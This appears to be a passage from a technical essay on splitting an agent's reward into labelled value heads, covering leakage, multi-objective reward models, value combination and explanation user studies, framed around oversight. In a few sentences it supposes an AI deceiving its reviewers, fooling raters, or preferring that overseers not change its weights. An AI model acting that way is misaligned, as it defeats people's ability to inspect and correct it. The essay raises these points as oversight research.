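The outputs were probabilities, and the probability of a "4" depended on how far the image was from the boundary between 4s and everything else. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so even when an image was almost certainly not a 4, small differences in the probability contained information about which digit it was. The output for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the concept outputs as a projection of the image onto a few directions, which preserves some of the image's structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless, randomly defined concepts leaked information in this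 way, and that using more of them leaked more information.

A food head's output is also a graded number, so it will carry stray information. Whether this does harm depends on who or what uses the output. A trained network can decode patterns in small differences that a fixed sum can't. If an overseer trains a deception detector on the scorecard and finds that it relies heavily on the food head, that doesn't show that the deception has anything to do with food.

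Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had labelled outputs for only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier given the true signs of those two numbers scored 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two outputs also carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled output for the missing number didn't help, since that output didn't reliably learn to represent it. In a separate test with digits, the team used a method that makes the concept outputs uncorrelated, but each output could still reveal the other concepts. Uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related, as when a number is equally likely to be positive or negative and so has no correlation with its own square.

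The 2021 scheme avoids missing concepts as long as it has a head for every term of the reward. Someone listing the drives of a brain, or of an agent whose reward somebody else wrote, couldn't be sure the list covered every term.

### Measuring leakage, and a case for keeping some

High accuracy is no proof that an output is free of leakage, as the knee and bird models showed. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare how much a learned output reveals about the final answer with how much the true concept does:

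leakage of concept i = max(0, I(ĉ_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i, y)/H(y))

c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i is the model's output for it, and y is the final answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information, I, is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the concept or the output. Suppose the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present then removes about 38 per cent of the uncertainty. An output that fully revealed the answer would remove 100 per cent, so its leakage would be 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A second score measures how much the outputs reveal about one another, compared with how much the true concepts do.

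In one comparison, two models were perfectly accurate on the concepts and on the final task. When the team replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still got everything right. The other's accuracy fell to about 33 per cent, because its second stage had depended on information that the true concepts don't contain. The leakage score had identified the worse model beforehand. Across eight datasets, the score's correlation with this kind of drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

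Parisini and colleagues used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Training the concepts more strictly reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Removing relevant concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second stage that was too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. If the reward is a weighted sum, the simplest possible second stage, also a weighted sum, is exactly right for a critic, which is another reason to expect less leakage there. The team also examined models that represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves much more room for leakage. Earlier work on the bird images had removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts from such models with hardly any effect on how well they named the species, so the labelled concepts can't have contributed much.

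An engineer could adapt the score to a critic by replacing true concepts with actual returns. If a food head's output contained much more information about coming pain than the food itself did, the head's label would be incomplete. Other measures exist, including one in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), though the experiments supporting it are only a first check. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) try to prevent leakage by penalizing, during training, any information in an output that its own concept doesn't require.

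*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate. With labels for only 22 bird concepts, a model designed not to leak named the right species 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs was right 73.3 per cent of the time and was almost exactly as accurate about the 22 concepts.

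A model with that much spare room could ignore its labelled outputs. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalised wrong answers given when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, so that the second stage learned to use the labelled outputs for what their labels mean. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that counted most towards each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same as in the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when the penalty was left out. Two models without leakage, trained from different starting points, shared 4.5.

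This argument is good when the task is identifying birds, but less comforting when it is overseeing an AGI, because the 500 unlabelled outputs account for the improvement and nobody knows what they represent. Espinosa Zarlenga correctly replies that a model without leakage can't explain what its concepts leave out either. But such a model also can't act on what they leave out, and an overseer might gladly accept lower accuracy for that.

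### Heads that predict human ratings

Some methods for training chatbots also use labelled heads. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would judge an answer, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Most reward models produce a single score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., 2024) describes a reward model called ArmoRM, whose heads learn from separate ratings for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. A second, small network, the gate, sets how much each head counts for a given prompt. ArmoRM achieved the best results at the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so in this case separate heads didn't mean worse performance.

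ArmoRM's heads predict human ratings rather than future reward. Its honesty head estimates the honesty rating a finished answer would get, so an accurate label for it would be "rated honest". The arrival or absence of food corrects a food head. But if an answer fools the raters, a high rating is the correct prediction for the honesty head, and no later event will contradict it.

Ratings for different qualities tend to rise and fall together. A rater impressed by a long, confident answer may rate it highly for honesty, helpfulness and everything else, and predictors trained on those ratings will learn the same bias. If one of the predictors measures verbosity, as in ArmoRM, a designer can subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from the honesty score so that the adjusted honesty score is uncorrelated with verbosity. If the two original scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6,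 the multiple is 0.6.

This correction removes only the straight-line part of the relationship, a weakness Mahinpei and colleagues found in decorrelation generally. It is also right only on average, across the answers the designer used to calculate it. If honest answers really are a little longer because they include caveats, the correction removes some information about honesty along with the bias.

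More recent reward models haven't solved this. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model with one head for overall preference and others for particular attributes. Each head computes a different weighted sum of the same internal features. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that the combined attribute scores rise with overall preference, and that errors in the preference labels tend to occur alongside errors in the attribute labels. Both assumptions are plausible, and together they make the attribute heads harder to interpret. If the same errors affect all the labels, agreement between the heads is weak evidence that any of them is right.

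*IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on teaching language models to ask better research questions, keeps the heads more separate. Its reward model freezes the language model and trains only the heads, one for each objective, on human annotations. Training one head therefore can't change the features another uses, which was a source of interference in SAC-D. But the heads all use the same frozen features, and freezing doesn't separate two qualities that are correlated in the annotations.

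Separate heads seem to change how a reward model arrives at its score. *reward-lens* (2026) compares ArmoRM, which has 19 heads, with Skywork, a single-score model of the same size. For about 695 pairs of answers, the study estimated how far through each network's 32 layers the preference between the two answers formed. In Skywork, it formed about nine-tenths of the way through for every type of pair. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average and at a point that varied far more from pair to pair, which the study attributes to the multiple heads and the gate.

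None of this is evidence that the honesty head measures honesty. Testing that would require comparing answers where honesty doesn't appear alongside the features that usually accompany it, such as a short, blunt, true answer and a long, polished, false one.

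## How separate predictions are combined into one choice

Even if every label on a scorecard is accurate, the scorecard doesn't determine what the agent will do. Someone may expect comfort from staying on the couch and approval from going to the gym, but he can't do both at once. Byrnes argues that the brain has to weigh such considerations against each other to reach a single answer, and an overall score is the only way of doing this that makes sense to him. He suspects that even a bacterium needs one. Many bacteria alternate between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction, and their only decision is how often to tumble. A bacterium that has to find food and avoid toxins may combine its measurements of both into one estimate of how well it is doing, and tumble less while that estimate is rising.

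An agent that chooses by one overall score can still act on several drives. Byrnes gives the example of a reward equal to log(eating) + log(social status). Each extra unit of food or status adds less than the one before, so 4 units of food and 1 of status give about 1.39, while 2.5 units of each give about 1.83. An agent with this reward will almost certainly spend time on both.

### Predictions on different scales

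Strictly speaking, a choice requires only a ranking of the options, and the heads could produce one by voting. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier proof that limits what any such procedure can do. It treats the parts of an agent as voters and applies Arrow's theorem, a famous result about elections. If there are at least three possible actions, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

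- It works for any set of heads.
- It chooses an action that every head prefers.
- Its ranking of two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying all of one head's values by a constant makes no difference.
- No head always gets its way.

Adding the values violates the fourth condition, which matters if different people write the heads. Simpkins and Isbell simulated a rabbit on a five-by-five grid, where one module learned to find food and another to avoid a wolf. The rabbit chose the action with the highest total value. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit did worse on a separate score that counted both eating and survival. Their own method, Arbi-Q, did not have this problem. It adds an arbitrator that learns from its own reward which module's choice to follow in each situation, without ever comparing the modules' values.

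Arbi-Q would show an overseer which module was in control, but the reason for selecting it would be hidden in the arbitrator's single value. Byrnes's 2021 scheme avoids the problem of scale more simply. All its heads predict parts of one reward formula, and whoever wrote the formula has already decided how to weigh pain against food.

### Why the values add up

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of components:

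r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The agent follows a fixed policy. The value of its present state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come, where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and the numbers in brackets count steps from now:

V = E[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …]

Now replace each reward with its weighted sum, and collect the terms that belong to each component:

V = E[w₁(r₁(0) + γr₁(1) + …) + w₂(r₂(0) + γr₂(1) + …) + …]

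The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the components are correlated. Each bracket therefore becomes the value of one component:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

In the food-and-pain example, the weights are 1 and −1, so the value at A is 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36.

The proof requires every head to use the same discount factor. If the pain head used 0.5 and the food head used 0.9, the pain head would predict 0.25 at A, and the difference between the two predictions would be 0.56. The correct difference is 0.36 if both heads use 0.9, and zero if both use 0.5.

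MacGlashan and colleagues point out that each component can be a non-linear function of the situation, as long as the reward adds the components up. Byrnes's formula with logarithms meets this condition. But its first head would predict the logarithm of eating, so an overseer who read the output as an amount of food would overestimate the difference between nothing and a small snack, and underestimate the difference between a meal and a feast.

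### What goes wrong with a minimum

A weighted sum can't represent some preferences. Suppose one plan brings 1 unit of food and no approval, a second brings 1 unit of approval and no food, and a third brings 0.4 of each. Someone who needs both might well choose the third. But if the weights are positive and add up to 1, the third plan always scores 0.4, and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general limit of linear weighting, since no set of weights will select certain compromises.

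An agent that judged each plan by the smaller of its two amounts would choose the compromise. A fourth plan could be to flip a coin and follow either the first plan or the second. The food and approval heads would both correctly predict 0.5 for this plan, so the agent would prefer it to the compromise, even though it is certain to end up with either no food or no approval. The smaller amount is zero whichever way the coin lands, so its average is zero, but the agent uses the smaller of the two averages, which is 0.5. Better training wouldn't help, because each head predicts only its own signal, not whether the two signals arrive together.

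Rewards the agent has already received can also lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the smaller of its daily totals of food and water, and has already had 2 units of food and no water. One path offers 2 more units of food and 1 of water, and another offers 2 units of water. If the agent compares only the heads' predictions, it chooses the first path, because the smaller prediction is 1 there and 0 on the second. But the second path is better, because the day's totals would be 2 food and 2 water, compared with 4 food and 1 water on the first. This can't happen with a sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

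A designer could fix both faults by training another head to predict the final minimum directly, with the running totals among its inputs. The agent would then choose well, but that head's output would no longer divide into a part for food and a part for water.

### Whose behaviour each head assumes

The proof also assumed that all the heads predict the results of the same policy. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how important this assumption is. In their design, several subagents each have their own reward and learning process, and each reports a value for every available action. An arbitrator then takes the action with the highest total value. This is better than having each subagent recommend an action, because a recommendation doesn't show how much reward the subagent would lose if the arbitrator chose a different one.

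Russell and Zimdars compared two standard learning rules for the subagents. Sarsa bases each prediction on the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning bases it on the next action that would be best for the subagent's own reward, whether or not the agent takes it. The agent as a whole learns optimal behaviour if its subagents use Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning.

Combining predictions can go wrong, for example when an agent is at a junction with three goals, each one step away in a different direction. Each goal is worth 1, and the agent can collect it only once. Going from one goal to another takes two steps, back through the junction. The agent can also stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. Each goal has its own head, which learns by Q-learning and so estimates values as if it will control the agent from the next step on.

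If the agent stays put, each of the three heads predicts 0.9, because its goal can still be reached one step later. The total for staying is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the agent moves to one of the goals, that goal's head predicts 1. The other two goals are now a step further away, so their heads predict 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 each, and the total for moving is 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62. Staying has the higher total, so the agent stays. The totals are the same at every later step, so it stays forever and gets nothing.

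Each head is right about what it would do if it were in control, but they can't all be in control at once. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a situation an attractor. The agent prefers to stay where it is, so a random choice between equal options wouldn't free it, as it would Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. The agent gets stuck at this junction for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1, since 3γ is then greater than 1 + 2γ². In a larger world, an agent can also get stuck wandering among places from which every goal seems close.

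Heads that learn from the agent's actual behaviour avoid this problem. While the agent stays put, it reaches no goals, so the heads give staying a value of 0. Moving to a goal is worth at least 1, so the agent moves. Once it has learned to collect all three goals in turn, moving is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47, which is the return it gets. Waiting one step first is then worth 0.9 × 2.47, or about 2.22.

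The general reason is short. Let a* be the action with the highest total value in the next state, s′. If every head uses a* in its training target, the weighted targets add up to

r + γQ(s′, a*)

where Q is the total. Since a* is the action that maximises Q, this is exactly the target that ordinary Q-learning would use for the whole reward. Q-learning heads each put a different action in place of a*, and the sum of everybody's favourite futures can only be greater than or equal to the value of the best future they could share.

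Laroche and colleagues compare both methods with a third, in which every head assumes that the agent will act at random.

| What a head assumes the agent will do next | Do the values add up? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever is best for that head | No, the total can be too high | The agent may get stuck |
| Act at random | Yes, but for an agent that acts at random | The heads exaggerate danger |
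| Whatever has the highest total | Yes, for the actual agent | Each head must be able to predict the agent's choice |

The weakness in the last row is a practical one. Separate heads appeal to engineers largely because each needs only a small part of the world's state as input. A head for one piece of fruit needs only the positions of the agent and the fruit. But without the ghosts' positions, it can't predict that the agent is about to run from one, so it models the agent's behaviour incorrectly. The proof of optimal behaviour holds only if every head receives the full state. With restricted inputs, Laroche and colleagues can't guarantee that learning will converge, although it did in all their experiments.

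The three assumptions were tested in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts that move at random. When each head's predictions were based on that head controlling all later actions, with a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. When the predictions were based on random later actions, the player avoided fruit near ghosts and rarely finished the maze. When the heads were trained to predict the agent's actual choices, the player did almost as well as possible, though it had some trouble with the last few pieces.

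Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also fixed the problem with the Q-learning heads, which then performed near-optimally and learned slightly faster than the heads that predicted the agent's choices. But at that setting, fruit five steps away is worth only about one per cent of its full value, and this small signal disappeared when the team added random noise to the rewards. The heads that predicted the agent's choices did better even when the noise had 100 times the variance.

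An overseer has another reason to prefer on-policy heads. At the junction with three goals, the Q-learning scorecard shows 0.9 for each goal, so anyone reading it would expect the agent to set off for one of them.

With on-policy heads, however, the same total can be made up of different parts. Suppose that after the next step the agent will choose between a meal and a compliment that it values equally. The total is the same whichever it picks, but the food and approval predictions will change if the agent starts breaking the tie differently. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and warn that the separate values in their method have no particular meaning until they are added back together. That seems too strong for an agent whose policy has settled, because each value then forecasts its own component. But their reasons for splitting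 the reward have little to do with labels such as food or approval. One of their schemes sorts rewards by size, and another gives every head a copy of the whole reward. These splits may help an agent learn, but an observer can't use them to read its motives.

### Nearly 1,800 predictions in Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known success of separate heads used the assumption of random behaviour. It was in Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while avoiding four ghosts, and which had long been difficult for programs. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own part of the reward. They tested the resulting program from the normal start of the game and from random points in games that people had played.

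| Player | Normal start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |

The program learned close to 1,800 separate predictions, roughly one for each place on the game's four maps. Each was a number from 0 to 1 showing how soon a player moving at random would get there. To value a pellet, the program multiplied the prediction for the pellet's position by 10, the points for eating one. For a ghost, it multiplied the prediction by −1,000. It then added up these values for each action and took the action with the highest total.

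The predictions can be added together because they all assume the same random player. Their total is the value of each action if every later move is random. The actual player doesn't move at random, and van Seijen and colleagues were surprised by how well the total worked for navigating a maze. A likely reason is that a random walker also tends to reach nearby things sooner than distant ones.

Ghosts are different, because a player moving at random next to a ghost will often run into it. The program improved until it scored about 10,000 points and then got worse. As it learned more about the ghosts, it predicted more harm from them, and when only a few pellets were left, their values were too small to outweigh that harm. To fix this, the team rescaled the total for everything that earned points to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced the ghost multiplier to −10. The last pellet could then influence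 the program's choice about as much as a full board had.

With this repair, the winning program didn't maximise a fixed weighted sum, because the relative weight of points and danger varied with what was left to eat. An overseer reading the raw values for pellets and ghosts would also need to know the current rescaling to tell which had more influence on the choice.

The comparison with people also needs some care because the program started with the positions of all the objects and a good deal of knowledge about how the game is organised. The object positions alone don't explain the result, since a standard learning program scored only 2,423 with them and 2,168 without. In another experiment, the team's program reached 999,990, the highest score the game can display, but it used an additional head that memorised successful sequences of moves. Whenever the same level came up, this head in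 effect determined the next move by giving it a value too high for the other heads to outweigh.

### Changing the weights while the agent runs

An overseer can change the weights without retraining any heads, as in the Reward Bases model of hunger and thirst. In the food-and-pain example, doubling the weight on pain changes the value at A from 0.36 to 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09, so an agent free to avoid A would immediately do so.

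If the designer doubled the penalty, an ordinary critic that corrected half of each error would take five more painful runs before its value for A became negative.

Engineers can also change the weights during training. MacGlashan and colleagues found that some parts of a reward discourage an agent from exploring, so they added those parts to the total gradually.

But the new total is only as accurate as the old predictions, which describe what the agent used to do. Suppose again that B has a side exit with neither pain nor food. Under the old weights, going on from B was worth 0.40, so the agent never took the exit. Under the new weights, going on is worth 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10, so the agent would leave. Entering A is therefore harmless now, and its value should be 0. But the heads at A still predict the pain of going on, so the total there is −0.09. If the agent could avoid A by accepting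 a penalty of 0.05, it would do so, and it might then never discover that the penalty was unnecessary.

The error is limited if the predictions were accurate for the old policy. An agent that chooses by the reweighted values will then do at least as well, by the new weights, as if it had kept following the old policy. It may still miss a better policy that only makes sense under the new weights. Changing the weights also has no immediate effect on actions the agent takes out of habit, without consulting the critic.

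Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the same sum and partly solve this problem. The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features of each step, such as whether the agent picked up an object of a certain kind. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature under a given policy. When the weights change, multiplying each total by its new weight and adding the results immediately gives the policy's new value. A head that predicts an innate signal is a successor feature whose feature is that signal.

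Barreto and colleagues also have the agent keep predictions for several policies at once. For each available action, the agent works out the new value under every stored policy and uses the highest. Suppose the agent in the example had also stored a policy of leaving at B. Under that policy, the predictions for food and pain at A are both 0, so the value there is 0 under any weights. Since 0 is higher than −0.09, the agent enters A instead of giving something up to avoid it. The result is never worse than the best of the stored policies, again assuming accurate predictions, but the number of predictions is now the number of features times the number of policies. The agent can also learn the features itself, in which case the weights refer to quantities that nobody has named.

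### Whether separate rewards add anything to a single one

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single numerical reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that this number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded learning with several objectives as a solution to special cases, and expected solutions to the general problem to cover those cases too.

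Vamplew and colleagues replied that this is backwards, because a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. Besides the compromises that no weighting can select, they mention goals in strict order of priority, where an agent may never give up any safety for any gain in performance. No single number can fully represent such an ordering. They also cite biology, where several separate mechanisms track salt in the body, including taste, signals from swallowing it and sensors for the concentration of the blood. Their account of the brain's learning system as a whole relies partly on one by Byrnes, so their agreement with him isn't independent support.

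These arguments about what an agent can do are weaker than they look. A single number can work where a weighted sum fails, since a designer can reward the agent at the end of the day with the smaller of its two totals. A single number can't represent a strict order of priority if both quantities vary continuously, but such an order also works badly with learned predictions. Two plans will almost never have exactly the same predicted safety, so performance would hardly ever affect the choice. Designers who want priorities usually set a threshold instead, above which a plan counts as safe enough.

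Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is dangerous. Silver and his co-authors had imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and that learns about tides, tools and persuading people in order to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine turns everything into paperclips. But an agent that maximises a weighted sum of ten badly chosen rewards could be just as dangerous. Including safety among the rewards and giving it enough weight would help, and this can be done even when a single formula combines the rewards.

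Byrnes raised a similar objection with researchers working on learning with several objectives, one of whom co-wrote the reply to Silver. He asked whether one could describe calculating a list of values and then combining them with some function as ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. One of the researchers answered that this was partly a matter of words, but that they combine the values when the agent chooses an action, not while it learns.

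Byrnes still wants separate values for inspection and fast correction, neither of which requires the agent to behave differently. He thinks no single objective, however complicated, can provide either. The additivity proof supports him on both points. With fixed weights, splitting the reward doesn't change the correct value of any action, so the agent performs no worse if Silver and his co-authors add the components up first, but the components can't then be recovered from their sum.

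Vamplew and colleagues also make these two points, and they describe a case that combines inspection and correction. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to the products and lost production. A system with separate values could recognise that the trade-off was new and hand the decision to a person, or shut down safely if nobody was available. If there was no time for that, it could act and report the trade-off it had made, so that people could later adjust the weight given to each value. They admit that a superhuman system might be able and motivated to deceive the people reviewing it. Such a system might also prefer that nobody changed those weights.

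## Reading an explanation from the separate values

To review a decision like the one about the parrot, a person needs to know what the agent gave up and what it gained. If the agent has separate values, the person can work this out by subtraction alone.

Suppose the agent in the food-and-pain example can also reach the food from A by a longer, painless route. The meal is the same size but comes on the fifth move instead of the third, so the food head predicts 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

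| | Longer route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.656 | 0.810 | −0.154 |
| Pain, counted as negative | 0 | −0.450 | +0.450 |
| Total | 0.656 | 0.360 | +0.296 |

The agent takes the longer route because that route has the higher total. The totals alone show only that the longer route is better by 0.296. The separate differences show that the agent gives up 0.154 of predicted food to avoid 0.45 of predicted pain.

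Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, call this list of differences a reward difference explanation. For each component *c*, they calculate:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Here a₁ is the action the agent prefers in state *s*, and a₂ is the alternative somebody is asking about. A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Each value includes its sign and weight, so a head used only for monitoring contributes nothing. If the agent always picks the action with the highest total, these differences decide the choice, but an agent with a separately trained policy may act for other reasons.

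The reason the agent takes the longer route depends on the alternative. Compared with staying at A, where there is neither food nor pain, the longer route is better by 0.656 on food and equal on pain, so the agent takes it for the food. Compared with the short route, the agent takes it to avoid pain. Both explanations are correct, and an overseer who asks about only one alternative could easily miss the other explanation.

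### A shorter list of reasons

A chart with two bars is easy to read, but one with hundreds wouldn't be. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. They first add up the disadvantages of a₁, ignoring the minus signs:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over every component where Δ_c is negative

The positive half of the minimal sufficient explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than *d*. Adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds *d* gives this set. In the two-route example, *d* is 0.154 and the difference for avoided pain is 0.45, so avoided pain is a sufficient reason by itself.

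The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why the agent needed every reason in MSX⁺. Its threshold is the sum of those reasons without the smallest one:

v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, over the components in MSX⁺

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size is greater than *v*. In the two-route example, MSX⁺ contains only one reason, so *v* is zero and MSX⁻ is the lost food.

The method is more useful with more heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan beats its alternative by 0.45 on pain, 0.20 on approval and 0.05 on warmth, but is worse by 0.50 on food and 0.08 on harm to other people. The disadvantages total 0.58. The 0.45 from avoiding pain doesn't outweigh even the lost food, but pain and approval together make 0.65, which outweighs both disadvantages. The short explanation is that the agent chose the plan to avoid pain and gain approval, and needed both reasons because of the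 lost food.

This explanation leaves out the harm to other people. The method keeps whatever counted most in the agent's choice, which may not be what matters most to the overseer. An agent that gives little weight to harming people will have a small bar for it, and the method drops small bars. Anyone using the method for safety should always display certain heads, however small their bars are.

### Finding faults in simple agents

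Juozapaitis and colleagues needed accurate values for actions the agent rejects as well as those it takes. They trained each head on the assumption that the agent would next take the action with the highest total value. They proved that the heads converge on the correct predictions for the best policy when a table stores every value separately. The agent still has to try bad actions during training to learn what they lead to.

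One case study used Cliffworld, a small grid containing cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. Each of the agent's heads had learned its values as if it would control all later moves. The agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out, and the separate values showed why. The gold head predicted extra gold after any move that didn't end the game, on the assumption that the agent would go back for it. The treasure head's predictions were based on the agent still being able to take the treasure later. The agent never went back for the gold or took the treasure.

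In Lunar Lander, the team examined an agent that landed well. For a choice it made near the landing pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the rewards for low speed and for getting closer to the pad. These are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. The team had expected the risk of crashing to matter most, but the crash penalty hardly influenced this choice or most of the others they looked at. The penalty may still have been important in training. Each comparison changes one action and assumes that the agent flies well afterwards, so neither option may carry much risk of a crash.

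In these case studies, specialists who had built the agents read the bars. User studies have tested whether the bars also help people who know less.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games. The team wrote a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects on each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. The agent's critic had six heads, with labels such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged".

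One group saw reward bars, one for each head under each possible attack. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an output. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants guessed which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

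The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would arise about once in 200 experiments if the explanations had no effect). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the team pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The equivalent result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

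The two explanations helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Only eight people noticed an error in the agent's predictions, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent predicted heavy losses from damaging its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned by Sarsa from the actions it took during training, which included some random attacks on allies, and its predictions still included those attacks after they had stopped. The bars showed an error that the total would have hidden, but most of the people who saw them missed it.

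The bars were less helpful for predicting what the agent would do, and no group improved over the session. At one decision, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, and 77 per cent of participants guessed wrong. About two-thirds of those who guessed right had seen reward bars. At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. The agent's own health was important in that decision, and the saliency maps showed this better than the bars did.

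At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Participants complained about the amount of information, and those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. The critic had only six heads, and the 30,000 that Byrnes suggests would be unreadable without some way of choosing which to show.

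### Reward bars and summaries of behaviour

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether people can tell what an agent cares about, which is closer to Byrnes's question. They ran two online experiments. After excluding careless or unusually fast participants, they had 127 people in the first, about cars on a simulated highway, and 159 in the second, about Ms. Pac-Man.

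The highway agents differed in how much reward they got for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the rightmost lane. For example, one called "Fast and Furious" got 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. The Ms. Pac-Man agents gave different priorities to ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

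Half the participants saw reward bars with still images of the game, and half saw short videos without bars. Within each half, some saw moments where the choice of action mattered a lot, selected by a method called HIGHLIGHTS, and the rest saw moments picked at random.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments, whichever moments the videos showed. HIGHLIGHTS helped only people without bars, and only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when two preferences were close. For Fast and Furious, people with both were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for bars with random moments, 26 per cent for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18 per cent for random videos.

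This is the best evidence that ordinary people can use the bars, but Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. Participants had to rank the agent's rewards, and the bars showed a value for each one. The Ms. Pac-Man version also showed bars only for the action the agent chose, so it didn't test explanations that compare one action with another.

Another weakness of the agents' heads was that each learned as if it would control all later actions, the method that led to the wall in Cliffworld. People could therefore have learned an agent's priorities correctly from bars that poorly predicted its later actions. Higher accuracy didn't make people more confident or satisfied, so asking users whether they like the bars would be a poor way to evaluate them.

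### Identifying a goal and fixing a fault

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found the same problem with self-assessment. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people then used four kinds of explanation to try to identify which goal an agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

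| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

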